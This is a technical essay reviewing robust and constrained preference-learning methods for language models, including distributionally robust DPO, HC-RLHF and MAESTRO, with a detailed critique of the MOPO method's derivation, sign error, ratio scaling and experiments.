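Distributionally robust versions of DPO go back to an adversary that reweights records, but apply it to the training loss. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) cites two papers on the approach, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* and *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. Write ℓ_i for the loss on comparison i, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice. With a KL limit, the same derivation as for the win rate gives

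worst-case loss = min over χ > 0 of { χ ln( (1/N) Σ_i exp(ℓ_i/χ) ) + χε }.

The adversary now gives more weight to comparisons that the model predicts badly. If 90 per cent of raters choose y over y′, ordinary training fits a probability of 0.9. At that fit, with χ held at 1, each comparison won by y′ gets nine times the weight of one won by y, so comparisons won by y′ make up half of the total weight. Minimising the worst-case loss gives a probability of 0.75 instead. In DPO, this halves the gap between ln ρ(y) and ln ρ(y′), so the policy favours y less strongly.

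This caution helps if the minority represents a group of users who will be more common after deployment. But if it consists of labelling mistakes, the adversary gives them extra weight when the developer would want to give them less. The guarantee limits the average loss only on populations that are reweightings of the training comparisons within the radius. This loss measures how well the model predicts choices between logged answers, so a low worst-case loss doesn't ensure that the policy's own answers win often enough.

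"Robust" can also refer to an adversary that changes rewards. The 2026 Robust DPO framework of Ahmed, Wang and Wang optimises the worst-case reward within a data-dependent uncertainty set, and obtains the policy by fine-tuning an ordinary DPO model. It is closer to the method of Zhu and colleagues than to reweighting.

### Testing the finished policy

None of these methods checks the finished policy on new data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds such a check in HC-RLHF, a two-stage method that builds on Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF, from 2023, trains a reward model on helpfulness labels and a cost model on harmlessness labels, then maximises average reward while keeping average cost below a limit.

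During training, the average cost plus a margin has to stay below the limit:

average cost + K · standard deviation of cost ≤ limit.

Chittepu and colleagues make K larger than a single confidence bound would need, to offset the selection bias from evaluating many policies on the same data. K is four times the usual margin for a training batch plus twice the margin that the later test will use. Unlike the multiplier in COptiDICE, this constraint changes which answers the policy avoids, because the gradient includes the standard deviation and so penalises answers with unusually high costs more heavily.

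In the second stage, the trained model answers prompts that training didn't use, and the cost model scores the answers. From m scores, a t-test gives the upper bound

average cost + t · standard deviation / √m.

If this is at or below the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ. The proof does not depend on the large margin in training, which only makes the model more likely to pass.

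The theorem assumes that the average score is normally distributed and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. It also defines cost as the cost model's score, so if training leads the model to give harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, the test will pass them too. The pessimism in HC-RLHF accounts for chance variation in prompts and answers, whereas the adversary of Zhu and colleagues accounts for errors in the learned reward.

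To test the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters 30 times on resampled datasets of 1,000 examples, with δ = 0.1. None of the 30 models exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. An algorithm with a true failure rate of 10 per cent would achieve this about 4 per cent of the time if the runs were independent. All 30 candidates also passed the safety test. The experiment therefore shows that training produced safe models by this measure, but not whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

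They also tested five increasingly strict limits, from 0 to −12, training a three-billion-parameter model once at each limit. Safe RLHF met the first three limits and failed at −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, with 25 ties. This comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on the cost model.

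A developer could apply the same idea to human comparisons by reserving some of them and computing the importance-weighted lower bound only on those. The radius for a fixed policy is then enough, however many policies training considered. Reserving half the data makes the margin below the estimate about 1.41 times as wide, compared with about 1.57 times for a uniform guarantee over ten policies on the full dataset. The two margins are equal at five policies. Real training considers far more than five, so the held-out bound will usually be tighter, although the policy then has only half the data to learn from. The advantage disappears if the developer keeps retraining and testing on the same reserved comparisons until a model passes.

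Constrained preference learning doesn't always use pessimism. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a conversation as a continuing sequence and needs no reward model. It proves how quickly its two algorithms converge as the number of preference queries grows, though a developer with a fixed dataset can't make more queries.

### An adversary that chooses the weights of the objectives

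Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, describe MAESTRO, whose adversary chooses how much each objective counts. They train a single model that takes its priorities from the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". If w is the list of weights and J_w(π) the weighted sum of average rewards when the model receives that instruction, the problem is

maximise over π: min over D of the average of J_w(π), with w drawn from D,

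where D is a distribution over weights.

Earlier methods fixed D, the distribution over weights, before training, but the best choice depended on the objectives. Sampling mostly balanced weights was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it left the model unable to offer a proper range of trade-offs, and sampling near the extremes restored that range. MAESTRO starts with all weights equally likely. At each step, it scores a batch of answers and moves D towards the weights for which the model's answers received low rewards. D stays within the Dirichlet family, a standard set of distributions over weights that sum to 1, and limits on its parameters stop it from becoming too concentrated.

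The worst case is a lower bound on the average reward under any fixed distribution in the family. Lee, Cho and Park also show that a single model that comes within a small margin of the best achievable result for every set of weights will be close to the Pareto front wherever all the weights are positive. On the Pareto front, no objective can improve without another getting worse. In experiments on two dialogue datasets and a summarisation task, MAESTRO reached the best front on most tasks. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as many as any alternative needed.

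This adversary guards against neglecting some users' priorities but treats the reward models' scores as correct, so its lower bound doesn't account for a dataset that is small or unrepresentative by chance. It also sets no threshold on any single objective, because it scores the model on a weighted sum, and a user can ask for a model that is only 20 per cent harmless.

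## A lower bound for preference constraints: the MOPO method, 2025 to 2026

MOPO sets a separate threshold for each secondary objective and uses a KL-bounded adversary to check whether the policy meets it. Akhil Agnihotri, Rahul Jain, Deepak Ramachandran and Zheng Wen released a first version in May 2025 and published a revised one at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The method closely follows COptiDICE but uses preferences instead of rewards and costs. Its derivation gives a valid lower bound, but a sign error in the published training losses turns this into an upper bound. The published importance ratios can also be hundreds of times too large. It is unclear whether the experiments used the formulas as printed.

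### The policy's problem

Write p(y) for the average probability that answer y beats an answer from μ on the primary objective, and q(y) for the same average on a secondary objective. Agnihotri and colleagues solve for the importance ratio instead of the policy:

maximise over ρ: Σ_y π_ref(y) ρ(y) p(y) − τ Σ_y π_ref(y) ρ(y) ln ρ(y)

subject to: Σ_y π_ref(y) ρ(y) q(y) ≥ b.

The second sum in the objective is the KL divergence from the reference policy, written in terms of ρ. Each additional secondary objective adds one constraint. The problem is strictly concave in ρ, so it has only one solution.

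With a multiplier λ on the constraint, the derivative with respect to ρ(y) is zero when

p(y) + λ q(y) − τ ( ln ρ(y) + 1 ) = 0,

which gives the closed form

ρ(y) = exp( (p(y) + λ q(y)) / τ − 1 ).

An answer's ratio grows exponentially with its primary win rate plus λ times its secondary win rate. Training raises λ while the constraint is unmet, which moves the policy towards answers with higher secondary win rates.

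The new policy in the running example could have come from this formula. Suppose that A, B and C have primary win rates of about 0.41, 0.50 and 0.63. At λ = 0 and τ = 0.08, the value in the published experiments, their ratios are in the proportions 1/3 to 1 to 5. The policy's primary win rate is 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the reference policy. If the developer knew the true secondary win rates, training would raise λ to about 0.43, because the policy's secondary win rate of 0.42 is below the threshold of 0.5. The policy would then give C 21 per cent of the time instead of 50, which would raise its secondary win rate to 0.5 and lower its primary win rate to 0.49. But the secondary win rate estimated from the 100 comparisons is 0.52, so λ stays at zero and the policy keeps favouring C.

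For this reason, Agnihotri and colleagues constrain a lower bound on each secondary objective but leave the primary estimate unadjusted, as Lee and colleagues did with the reward estimate. However, the closed form depends on somewhat more than that estimate ranking the answers correctly. Overestimating every primary win rate by 0.1 doesn't change the policy, because its probabilities are normalized to sum to 1, but overestimating only C's win rate by 0.1 multiplies C's probability relative to the other answers by about 3.5.

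### The adversary's problem

For each secondary objective, an adversary looks for the distribution of answers that makes the policy's win rate lowest:

minimise over π_adv: Σ_y π_adv(y) ρ(y) q(y)

subject to: KL(π_adv ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε and Σ_y π_adv(y) = 1.

Proposition 3.3 of the ICML version reduces this to a search over the dual variable χ, as in the general derivation:

lower bound = max over χ > 0 of { −χ ln E[ exp( −ρ(y) q(y ≻ y′) / χ ) ] − χε }.

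Here q(y ≻ y′) is the probability that y beats a particular comparison answer y′, and E is the average over y from π_ref and y′ from μ. Each answer's probability under the adversarial distribution is proportional to its reference probability times exp(−ρ(y) q(y)/χ). Agnihotri and colleagues considered the bootstrap for this bound but rejected it, as Lee and colleagues had, because it takes too much computation.

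### One training step

Each step draws batches of comparisons and then makes four updates:

1. It moves χ towards the value that gives the bound, using the ratios from the previous step.
2. It raises λ if the bound is below the threshold and lowers it, though never below zero, if the bound is above.
3. It recomputes the ratios from the closed form with the new λ.
4. It trains the language model to imitate the logged answers, weighting each by its ratio.

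The last update is necessary because a list of ratios can't generate text. It maximises the average of ρ(y) ln π(y) over answers from π_ref, and the policy that does this has those ratios. In the running example, the 60 records for A have a total weight of 20, the 30 records for B a total of 30, and the 10 records for C a total of 50. A model that fits these weights answers A 20 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 50 per cent, as intended.

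As in COptiDICE, the adversary's weights affect the policy only through λ.

Agnihotri and colleagues also let the user choose the primary objective after training. To avoid storing a separate language model for each choice, they train one shared model with an output layer for each possible primary objective.

Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on MOPO, adds another way to set λ, which the ICML version also includes. It uses a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that rises steeply as the policy approaches the threshold. The multiplier becomes

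λ = σ / max( win rate − b, σ² ),

where σ shrinks during training. At σ = 0.1, λ is 10 while the constraint is unmet and 2 when the policy clears the threshold by 0.05. The formula contains the point estimate, so as printed this variant has no pessimism at all.

### A moving reference and a moving threshold

Two parts of MOPO have no counterpart in COptiDICE. The first is a lagged reference policy. At regular intervals (every 500 steps in the first version's settings), the algorithm replaces π_ref with the policy from one interval earlier. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that staying close to an already improved policy is better than staying close to the original model, and they report that the lagged reference makes training more stable.

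Updating the reference policy also weakens the KL penalty. In one round of training against a fixed reference, the closed form multiplies each answer's probability by exp((p + λq)/τ) and then rescales. A second round against the resulting policy multiplies by the same factor again, so two rounds have the same effect as one round with half the τ. If λ stays the same and each round reaches its optimum, the 10,000 steps of the published schedule contain the equivalent of ten such rounds, and a τ of 0.08 would have the effect of 0.008. Real training may fall well short of each optimum, but τ no longer limits how far the final policy can be from the original model.

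The logged answers still come from the original model, so Agnihotri and colleagues weight each one by the ratio of its probability under the lagged policy to its probability under π_ref. This weight is correct if π_ref is always the original model. The printed algorithm overwrites π_ref at each update, so after a few updates the ratio would be between two recent policies. A developer can avoid this by keeping the original model's probabilities in the denominator.

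The second addition is a moving threshold. Agnihotri and colleagues first prove a rule for choosing a fixed threshold so that the solution lies on the Pareto front. A developer orders the front's points by their value on the secondary objective, finds where the starting policy would fit, and sets the threshold no lower than the value of the point just below it. The proof uses average rewards, which they convert to win rates by assuming that the gap in reward between two answers has the same symmetric spread for every policy. This assumption often fails. For example, a policy that usually gives mediocre answers and occasionally an excellent one can have a high average reward and a low win rate. The proof also leaves out the KL penalty, which, with a large enough τ, keeps the solution close to the reference policy even if another policy is better on every objective.

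The rule requires knowing the front, and Agnihotri and colleagues consider it too conservative and too expensive for practical use. Instead, whenever they update the reference, they set

b = 0.9995 × the estimated secondary win rate of the policy from one interval earlier.

This constraint requires each policy to be almost as good as a recent one. The developer doesn't fix the threshold in advance, so it can fall if the estimated win rate falls.

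| Part of the method | COptiDICE | MOPO |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity maximised | Average reward minus a divergence penalty | Primary win rate minus a KL penalty |
| Constraint | Upper bound on cost at or below a limit | Lower bound on secondary win rate at or above b |
| Importance ratio | Share of time in a state and action, relative to the log | Probability of an answer, relative to π_ref |
| Condition that makes the ratios a valid policy | Flow condition, with a price for each state | None in the printed problem |
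| Centre of the adversary's KL limit | The logged records | π_ref |
| Condition on the adversary's ratios | Flow condition | None |
| Getting a policy from the ratios | Weighted imitation | Weighted imitation |
| Reference | Fixed dataset | Updated at intervals |
| Limit or threshold | Fixed by the developer | Updated at intervals |

### The sign in the training losses

The exponent in a lower bound has to be negative, so that the records that add most to the win rate get the least weight. Proposition 3.3 has the minus sign. The losses that train χ, Equations 8 and 28 in the ICML version, have a plus:

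loss(χ) = χ ln( (1/N) Σ_i exp( +ρ(y_i) · label_i / χ ) ) + χε.

The algorithm minimises this over χ. The minimum is the highest win rate an adversary could produce within the radius, so it is an upper bound.

For the new policy in the running example, the published radius of 0.15 gives a lower bound of about 0.15 and an upper bound of about 1.27. The printed loss is the upper bound, but the update for λ compares it with the threshold as if it were the lower bound. With a threshold of 0.5, this lowers λ when the correct bound would raise it. An upper bound is never below the point estimate, so the printed version is more lenient than using no adversary. Increasing ε should make training more cautious, but here it makes training even more lenient.

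The first version and the thesis have the plus sign in the proposition as well. There, another minus sign stands in front of the whole expression, so the supposed lower bound is the upper bound with its sign reversed. The table shows the values that the printed formulas give for the example, computed on all 100 records at once:

| Version | Proposition | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| First version, May 2025 | −1.27 | 1.27 |
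| Thesis, December 2025 | −1.27 | 1.27 |
| ICML version, 2026 | 0.15 | 1.27 |

In the first version's proof, the adversary's problem is correct, and so is the condition for its minimum:

ρ(y) q(y) + χ ( ln( π_adv(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) + ζ = 0,

where ζ is the price of making the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the logarithm gives −ρ(y) q(y)/χ plus a constant, but the next line of the proof has a plus sign. Agnihotri and colleagues corrected this in the ICML version without changing the losses.

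The losses have the same form as those in COptiDICE, where the plus sign is correct because the adversary maximizes the estimated cost. Agnihotri and colleagues may have carried the sign over from there. The mistake may also be only in the typeset paper, with the correct sign in their code. The ICML appendix lists the open-source projects they built on, including the TRL library and the code for two competing methods, but we can't tell from these how they implemented MOPO's own loss.

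A developer who wants the lower bound has to add a minus sign to the exponent in the loss. The minimised loss is then the lower bound with its sign reversed, so the update for λ also has to use minus the loss. Changing only the exponent would cause a different problem. In the example, the loss would be −0.15, and the algorithm would use this as the policy's win rate. No policy could then reach a positive threshold, so λ would grow for as long as training continued.

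The plus sign would also be correct if the labels recorded defeats instead of wins. The constraint would then keep the upper bound on the defeat rate to at most 1 − b. This is equivalent to a lower bound on wins only if the ratios average exactly 1 both in the data and under the adversary's weights.

Once the sign is corrected, the moving threshold conflicts with the constraint, because the threshold comes from a point estimate while the constraint applies to a lower bound. In the running data the reference policy's estimated win rate is 0.56, so the next threshold would be just under 0.56, but at ε = 0.15 its lower bound is only 0.29. No policy over the three answers could have a bound above about 0.33, because the adversary can turn enough wins into defeats for every answer. Since no policy could meet the threshold, λ would keep rising, and training would favor the secondary objective almost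 regardless of the primary one. Setting the threshold as a fraction of the earlier policy's lower bound removes the conflict. The conflict doesn't appear with the printed plus sign, because a policy then always meets a threshold based on its own estimate.

### Ratios that are too large

The printed problem for ρ omits the constraint Σ_y π_ref(y) ρ(y) = 1, which makes the new policy's probabilities sum to 1. Without it, the closed form gives ratios on the wrong scale. For example, if every answer has a primary win rate of 0.5, with τ = 0.08 and λ = 0, no answer is better than another. The best policy is then the reference policy, and every ratio should be 1, but the formula gives exp(0.5/0.08 − 1), or about 190.

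In the running example, the formula gives about 64, 191 and 953 for A, B and C, when the correct ratios are 1/3, 1 and 5. The relative sizes are right, but the estimated secondary win rate becomes 99 instead of 0.52. The lower bound, even with the correct minus sign, becomes 28 instead of 0.15. Since a win-rate threshold is at most 1, the policy passes easily and λ remains at zero, so this error alone can switch off the constraint.

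COptiDICE has a counterpart to the missing condition. Lee and colleagues derive a formula for the ratio under any suitable divergence. With the KL divergence, it becomes exp(e/τ − 1), where e is an action's advantage. This is MOPO's formula with the advantage in place of p + λq. But the advantage includes the state multipliers ν, which adjust until the flow condition holds and the ratios average 1. MOPO has neither the flow condition nor a direct requirement that the ratios average 1.

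When there is only one prompt, the error doesn't affect the policy learned by imitation, because multiplying every weight by 190 doesn't change which policy fits best. With several prompts, the factor varies between them. If all the answers to one prompt have a primary win rate of 0.4 and all the answers to another have 0.6, the records for the second prompt get about 12 times as much weight, although the policy has nothing to learn from either prompt. A model with limited capacity would use more of it on the second prompt.

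One way to repair the scale is to divide each ratio by the average for its prompt, which requires many answers to the same prompt. Another is to compute π(y)/π_ref(y) directly from the language model trained in the imitation step. A language model's probabilities always sum to 1, so these ratios have the right average. Agnihotri and colleagues define the ratio this way when they set the moving threshold, so as printed, the threshold is on the scale of a win rate, but the quantity they compare with it is not. If their code computed both from the trained model, the scale would be correct.

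Estimating the closed form from a dataset creates another problem. As printed, Equation 27 averages the labels over all N records but doesn't give the answer y an index. If the average covers the whole dataset, every answer gets the same ratio and the policy learns nothing, so the formula needs a separate average for each answer.

For a language model, most answers occur only once, so the average for an answer is a single label. At τ = 0.08 and λ = 0, an answer that won would get about 268,000 times the weight of one that lost, so training would in effect imitate the winners and ignore the losers. An answer's probability would change in proportion to how often it wins, and τ would have almost no effect. A win rate of 0.6 instead of 0.5 would make an answer 1.2 times as likely relative to the reference policy, while the intended formula gives 3.5 times. A developer could train a model to predict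 the win rates, but the adversary would then have to account for that model's errors too.

The adversary's problem also omits the requirement on the average ratio. This omission has a much smaller effect, making the bound looser than necessary without letting an unsafe policy pass. In the running example, with correctly scaled ratios and the minus sign, adding the requirement raises the bound only from 0.146 to 0.150 at ε = 0.15. With the plus sign, adding it would reduce the result from 1.27 to 0.89, which is a possible win rate but still an upper bound.

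### Reweighting answers or reweighting records

In the bound as printed, the adversary chooses a distribution of answers close to π_ref. The developer already knows π_ref, because they can compute the probability of any answer from the language model. They are uncertain about how often people prefer each answer, which they can only estimate from a limited number of labels. The adversary can change how often answers occur but not how often people prefer them, so it doesn't address this uncertainty.

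In the running data, A, B and C won 60, 50 and 50 per cent of their comparisons. If the adversary cannot change these win rates and must keep the average ratio at 1, it can lower the estimate only from 0.52 to 0.51, even with a radius of 0.15, so the policy still passes. Without the requirement on the average ratio, it can lower the estimate to 0.26, but only by greatly understating how often the new policy gives C. An adversary that reweights whole records, including their labels, can also lower C's win rate by shifting weight from C's lucky wins to its defeats.

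Lee and colleagues centre their adversary on the records for this reason. MOPO's training losses do the same. They average over the logged comparisons and have the observed label in the exponent, so apart from the sign they describe an adversary that reweights records. The π_ref in the adversary's problem is then a slip of notation and should be the empirical distribution of the data. A developer who first estimated each answer's average win rate, and then applied the problem as printed to those averages, would get the weaker protection.

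Proposition 3.3 and the formula for the adversary's weights also have a smaller inconsistency in how they average over the comparison answers y′. The proposition takes the exponential for each pair of answers and then averages, which lets the adversary favour comparison answers that are hard to beat. The weights formula averages first and then takes the exponential, which keeps the comparison answers at their usual frequencies. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so the first order gives the lower of the two bounds. The difference can be slight. Suppose that μ gives two answers equally often, and that A, B and C each do 0.1 better than their true average against one and 0.1 worse against the other. At ε = 0.15, the first order gives a bound of 0.253 and the second gives 0.258.

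Replacing probabilities with labels has a larger effect. Labels can replace probabilities in the point estimate, but not inside an exponential. With unlimited data whose win rates exactly matched the true ones, a radius of 0.15 would give a bound of 0.13 if the adversary could reweight labels, about half the bound if it couldn't. The lower number is the relevant one for errors due to limited data, but these errors shrink as the data grow, and the radius should shrink with them.

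To reduce noise in training, Agnihotri and colleagues use each comparison twice, the second time with the answers swapped and the label reversed. One of the two labels is always 1 and the other 0, so the reference policy's estimated win rate becomes exactly 0.5 whatever the raters chose. This is right if μ and π_ref are the same model. In the running example they are different, and the swap would change the reference policy's estimate from 0.56 to 0.5. The second copy's answer also comes from μ, so its importance ratio needs μ in the denominator.

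### The corrected updates

A developer can combine these repairs without changing the overall method. The ratio for record i is the trained model's probability of the logged answer divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. The lower bound on a secondary objective, including the requirement that the ratios average 1, is

max over χ > 0 and β of { β − χ ln( (1/N) Σ_i exp( −ρ(y_i) · (label_i − β) / χ ) ) − χε }.

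Setting β = 0 gives the bound without that requirement. The update for λ then compares the bound with either a threshold the developer fixed or a fraction of an earlier policy's lower bound.

With these changes, the new policy in the running example fails the threshold of 0.5 at both the published radius and the coverage radius, so λ rises and the policy gives C less often. The closed form can still be used to weight the answers in the imitation step, provided the developer has usable estimates of each answer's win rates and normalises the weights within each prompt.

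## What the MOPO experiments tested

Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on small problems with known solutions and on five language models, where it beat the existing methods more often than not. But no language-model experiment compares a constraint on the lower bound with a constraint on the estimate, so the scores don't show how much the bound contributed.

### Problems with known solutions

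The simplest test has two objectives, three possible answers and a reference policy that gives each answer equally often. Each dataset contains only two or three comparisons, and training samples from them repeatedly for 20,000 steps.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Total order | On both objectives, the first answer beats the other two and the second beats the third | Settles on the first answer |
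| Partial order | The first and third answers both beat the second on both objectives, and each beats the other on one | Gives the first and third equal probability |
| Missing preferences | The first answer always beats the second on one objective, they win once each on the other, and the third never appears | Gives the third less probability as τ falls |

In the middle result, an equal split between the first and third answers may or may not be the right solution, because Agnihotri and colleagues don't report the threshold for this test. Under MOPO's closed form, the two answers get equal probability only if λ is 1, so that both objectives count equally. A low threshold should leave λ at zero and favour whichever answer is better on the primary objective.

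The adversary also has little to correct in these datasets. The labels are fixed, so there are no chance wins by rare answers for it to discount. The third answer's probability would drop even without pessimism, because the imitation step raises the probability only of answers in the data.

In another synthetic test, inputs and answers are numbers between 0 and 1. For one pair of rewards, the first peaks at an answer of 0.25 and the second at 0, so the best trade-offs all lie between those values. DPO missed large parts of the Pareto front, whether Agnihotri and colleagues trained it on one objective, on the comparisons where both objectives agreed, or on a weighted sum. MOPO came close to the front, and came closer with a weaker KL penalty.

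### Two objectives on five language models

The experiments used phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and four language models with seven or eight billion parameters, namely OpenChat-v3.5, Mistral-7b-v0.2, Zephyr-7b-beta and Llama-3.1-8B. For the Helpful Assistant task, Agnihotri and colleagues used about 160,000 prompts with preference labels from the data Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. The Reddit Summary task has 14,900 posts and their summaries. Each MOPO run took 10,000 steps with eight comparisons per step.

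They compared two versions of MOPO with four baselines:

- RiC puts the desired reward scores in the prompt.
- PARM trains a single model for all the objectives and takes the user's weights as an input.
- MODPO applies DPO to a weighted combination of rewards.
- The simplest baseline applies DPO only to comparisons where the objectives agree.

MOPO-LB is the log-barrier version, and "LB" does not stand for "lower bound". MOPO-Lag is the main version, which adjusts λ during training. "Lag" is short for Lagrangian and does not refer to the lagged reference policy.

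Each tuned model answered 3,000 test prompts, and separate reward models scored the answers for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness or faithfulness to the original post. Answers were only 64 tokens (roughly 50 words) for the assistant and 32 for summaries, so the scores don't reflect any harm that would appear later in a longer answer. For baselines that take weights, Agnihotri and colleagues reported the highest rewards across the weights they tried.

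The table shows average normalised rewards over five runs for two of the four objective pairs, with the primary objective listed first. "Pref1" is a reward model of human preferences between summaries.

| Model | Helpful, harmless: RiC | PARM | MOPO-Lag | Pref1, faithful: RiC | PARM | MOPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 0.23, 0.21 | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.29, 0.26 | 0.39, 0.36 | 0.47, 0.49 | 0.47, 0.45 |
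| OpenChat | 0.40, 0.33 | 0.38, 0.37 | 0.43, 0.41 | 0.40, 0.43 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.42 |
| Llama | 0.41, 0.47 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.46 | 0.40, 0.41 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.50, 0.49 |
| Mistral | 0.44, 0.41 | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.47 | 0.46, 0.44 | 0.43, 0.42 | 0.45, 0.42 |
| Zephyr | 0.43, 0.46 | 0.45, 0.48 | 0.53, 0.51 | 0.48, 0.44 | 0.52, 0.46 | 0.50, 0.44 |

Agnihotri and colleagues write in their abstract that MOPO's models "Pareto-dominate baselines", which means they do at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The experiments cover 20 combinations of five models and four pairs of objectives, and MOPO-Lag dominates every baseline in 12 of them. In four others, a baseline dominates MOPO-Lag. PARM dominates it for Mistral on helpfulness and harmlessness, and for phi-1.5 and Zephyr on the pref1 pair. RiC dominates it for Mistral on the pref1 pair. In the remaining four,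 MOPO-Lag is ahead on the primary objective and a baseline is ahead on the secondary one.

Many of these differences are within the noise, since the standard deviations over the five runs range from 0.01 to 0.08. Zephyr's 0.08 lead over PARM in helpfulness is large by comparison, but phi-1.5's 0.01 lead is not.

At least one baseline beats MOPO-Lag on the secondary objective in seven combinations and on the primary one in three. MOPO only has to keep the secondary objective above its threshold, so being beaten on that objective doesn't mean the constraint failed. But Agnihotri and colleagues don't report the thresholds next to these scores, so readers can't check whether the policies met them.

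### Three objectives

They also trained each model on helpfulness, humour and harmlessness together. These are the results for Zephyr on 2,000 prompts:

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.23 | −0.42 |
| RiC | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| MOPO-LB | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| MOPO-Lag | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

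Training on helpfulness alone shows why the other objectives need protection. Agnihotri and colleagues describe MOPO's trade-offs as the most balanced, but PARM's three scores are closer together. PARM also beat MOPO-Lag on harmlessness for all five models. On phi-1.5, PARM beat MOPO-Lag on all three objectives, although MOPO-LB did better still. On Mistral, it also scored higher than MOPO-Lag on helpfulness, 0.45 to 0.39. The three-objective results come without standard deviations.

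Bai and colleagues asked for judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness, not humour. Agnihotri and colleagues don't explain where the humour comparisons came from, though they state that MOPO uses reward models only for evaluation. If the humour reward model supplied the comparisons, it was used both to label the training data and to score the results.

### Response length and safety labels

In one test, Agnihotri and colleagues measured the constrained quantity directly. They required Zephyr's responses to stay between a minimum and a maximum length while becoming more helpful, and the mean length fell within the range in every case. Length is easier to constrain than a preference because tokens can be counted exactly, with no disagreement between raters. A limit on the mean also lets individual responses fall outside the range. They did not run the test without the pessimistic bound, so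 an ordinary constraint on estimated length might have worked equally well.

In the thesis, Agnihotri adds an experiment that constrains the probability that an answer is safe, instead of the probability that it beats another answer. Training used 30,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness, and 30,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, which has safety labels. In the next table, "helpfulness" is the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests instruction following. "Recognition" covers tests of bias, ethics and toxicity, and "harmless output" is the percentage of harmless responses to prompts meant to provoke harmful ones.

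| Method | Helpfulness | Recognition | Harmless output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO where objectives agree | 10.99 | 49.05 | 62.94 |
| MODPO | 7.34 | 46.42 | 68.91 |
| PARM | 14.71 | 48.35 | 69.71 |
| RiC | 13.15 | 42.41 | 75.76 |
| MOPO | 16.33 | 54.09 | 75.24 |

MOPO leads in two columns, and RiC is slightly ahead on harmless output. Agnihotri also varied the harmlessness threshold and plotted the resulting Pareto front against the baselines. The front shows which trade-offs a method can reach, but a policy on it can still miss the developer's threshold.

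Agnihotri counted every UltraFeedback answer as safe because people had filtered that dataset, and no reweighting can correct this weakness in the labels. If both halves of the data have equal weight, a policy with a safety rate of only 0.8 on the half with real safety labels can reach 0.9 overall.

### No comparison without the bound

All the published language-model settings use a radius ε of 0.15. The ablations separately vary the threshold factor β, the interval between reference updates, and τ, but not ε. Agnihotri and colleagues illustrate the difference between constraining the bound and constraining the estimate with a drawing of two policies, but don't measure how often either policy violates its constraint. On their conference poster, they again warn that errors in offline data can lead to violations, but don't report a count.

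The closest the experiments come to testing the bound is the comparison of MOPO-Lag with MOPO-LB, whose printed log-barrier formula uses the estimate instead of the bound. MOPO-Lag dominates MOPO-LB in 12 of the 20 two-objective combinations, and MOPO-LB dominates in six. Their average secondary scores are almost the same (0.45 and 0.44). With three objectives, MOPO-LB has the higher harmlessness score on four of the five models. These results don't isolate the effect of the bound, because the two versions also set λ differently. If the code has the same sign error as the printed loss, MOPO-Lag used an upper bound instead of a lower one.

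The ablations are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Agnihotri and colleagues report that performance on Llama-3.1-8B stays stable when β changes, and they present this as robustness. But performance would also stay stable if the constraint rarely affected training, for instance because the ratios were as inflated as the printed formula makes them. The phi-1.5 experiment is some evidence against that explanation, because they traced its Pareto front by varying the threshold, which would have had no effect if λ had stayed at zero.

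The scores are also in the wrong units for checking a constraint on win rates, because a harmlessness reward of 0.17 doesn't determine how often people would prefer the model's answer. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that MOPO "preserves performance on held-out comparisons". That would be relevant evidence, but they report reward scores on new prompts, not win rates on new comparisons.

The tests may also have been too easy to expose violations. Agnihotri and colleagues normalise rewards by the dataset's mean and standard deviation, so a score above zero should mean better than the average logged answer. In the two-objective results, every method scores above zero on both objectives, including the baselines without a threshold. In Lee and colleagues' tests of COptiDICE, the bound mattered most when the logged behaviour broke the limit, and the MOPO experiments include no clear case of this.

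Agnihotri and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of MOPO to future work, so theory doesn't cover what the experiments left untested. No other group appears to have published a replication or later comparison.

### An experiment that would isolate the bound

A direct test would change only ε between training runs, keeping the model, data and threshold the same. At ε = 0 the adversary can't change any weights, so the bound equals the estimate. The threshold would have to be fixed, because MOPO's moving threshold depends on earlier policies and would differ between runs. It would also have to be high enough that training without a constraint fails to meet it.

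The datasets should be small. For a policy as far from its reference as the one in the running example, the standard error with 160,000 comparisons is about 0.002, so the bound at the coverage radius would be almost the same as the estimate. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.028. A researcher could draw 20 separate sets of 1,000 comparisons from the Anthropic data and train on each at radii of 0, 0.0014 (the coverage radius), 0.015 and 0.15.

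To count violations, the researcher would generate new answers from each trained policy and from μ, and collect fresh judgements of which is better. About 2,500 comparisons per policy would give a standard error of 0.01 in the win rate. Human ratings on that scale would be expensive. Using a reward model with some randomness in its choices as the rater, in both training and evaluation, would lower the cost of measuring the true win rates, but the result would apply only to simulated raters.

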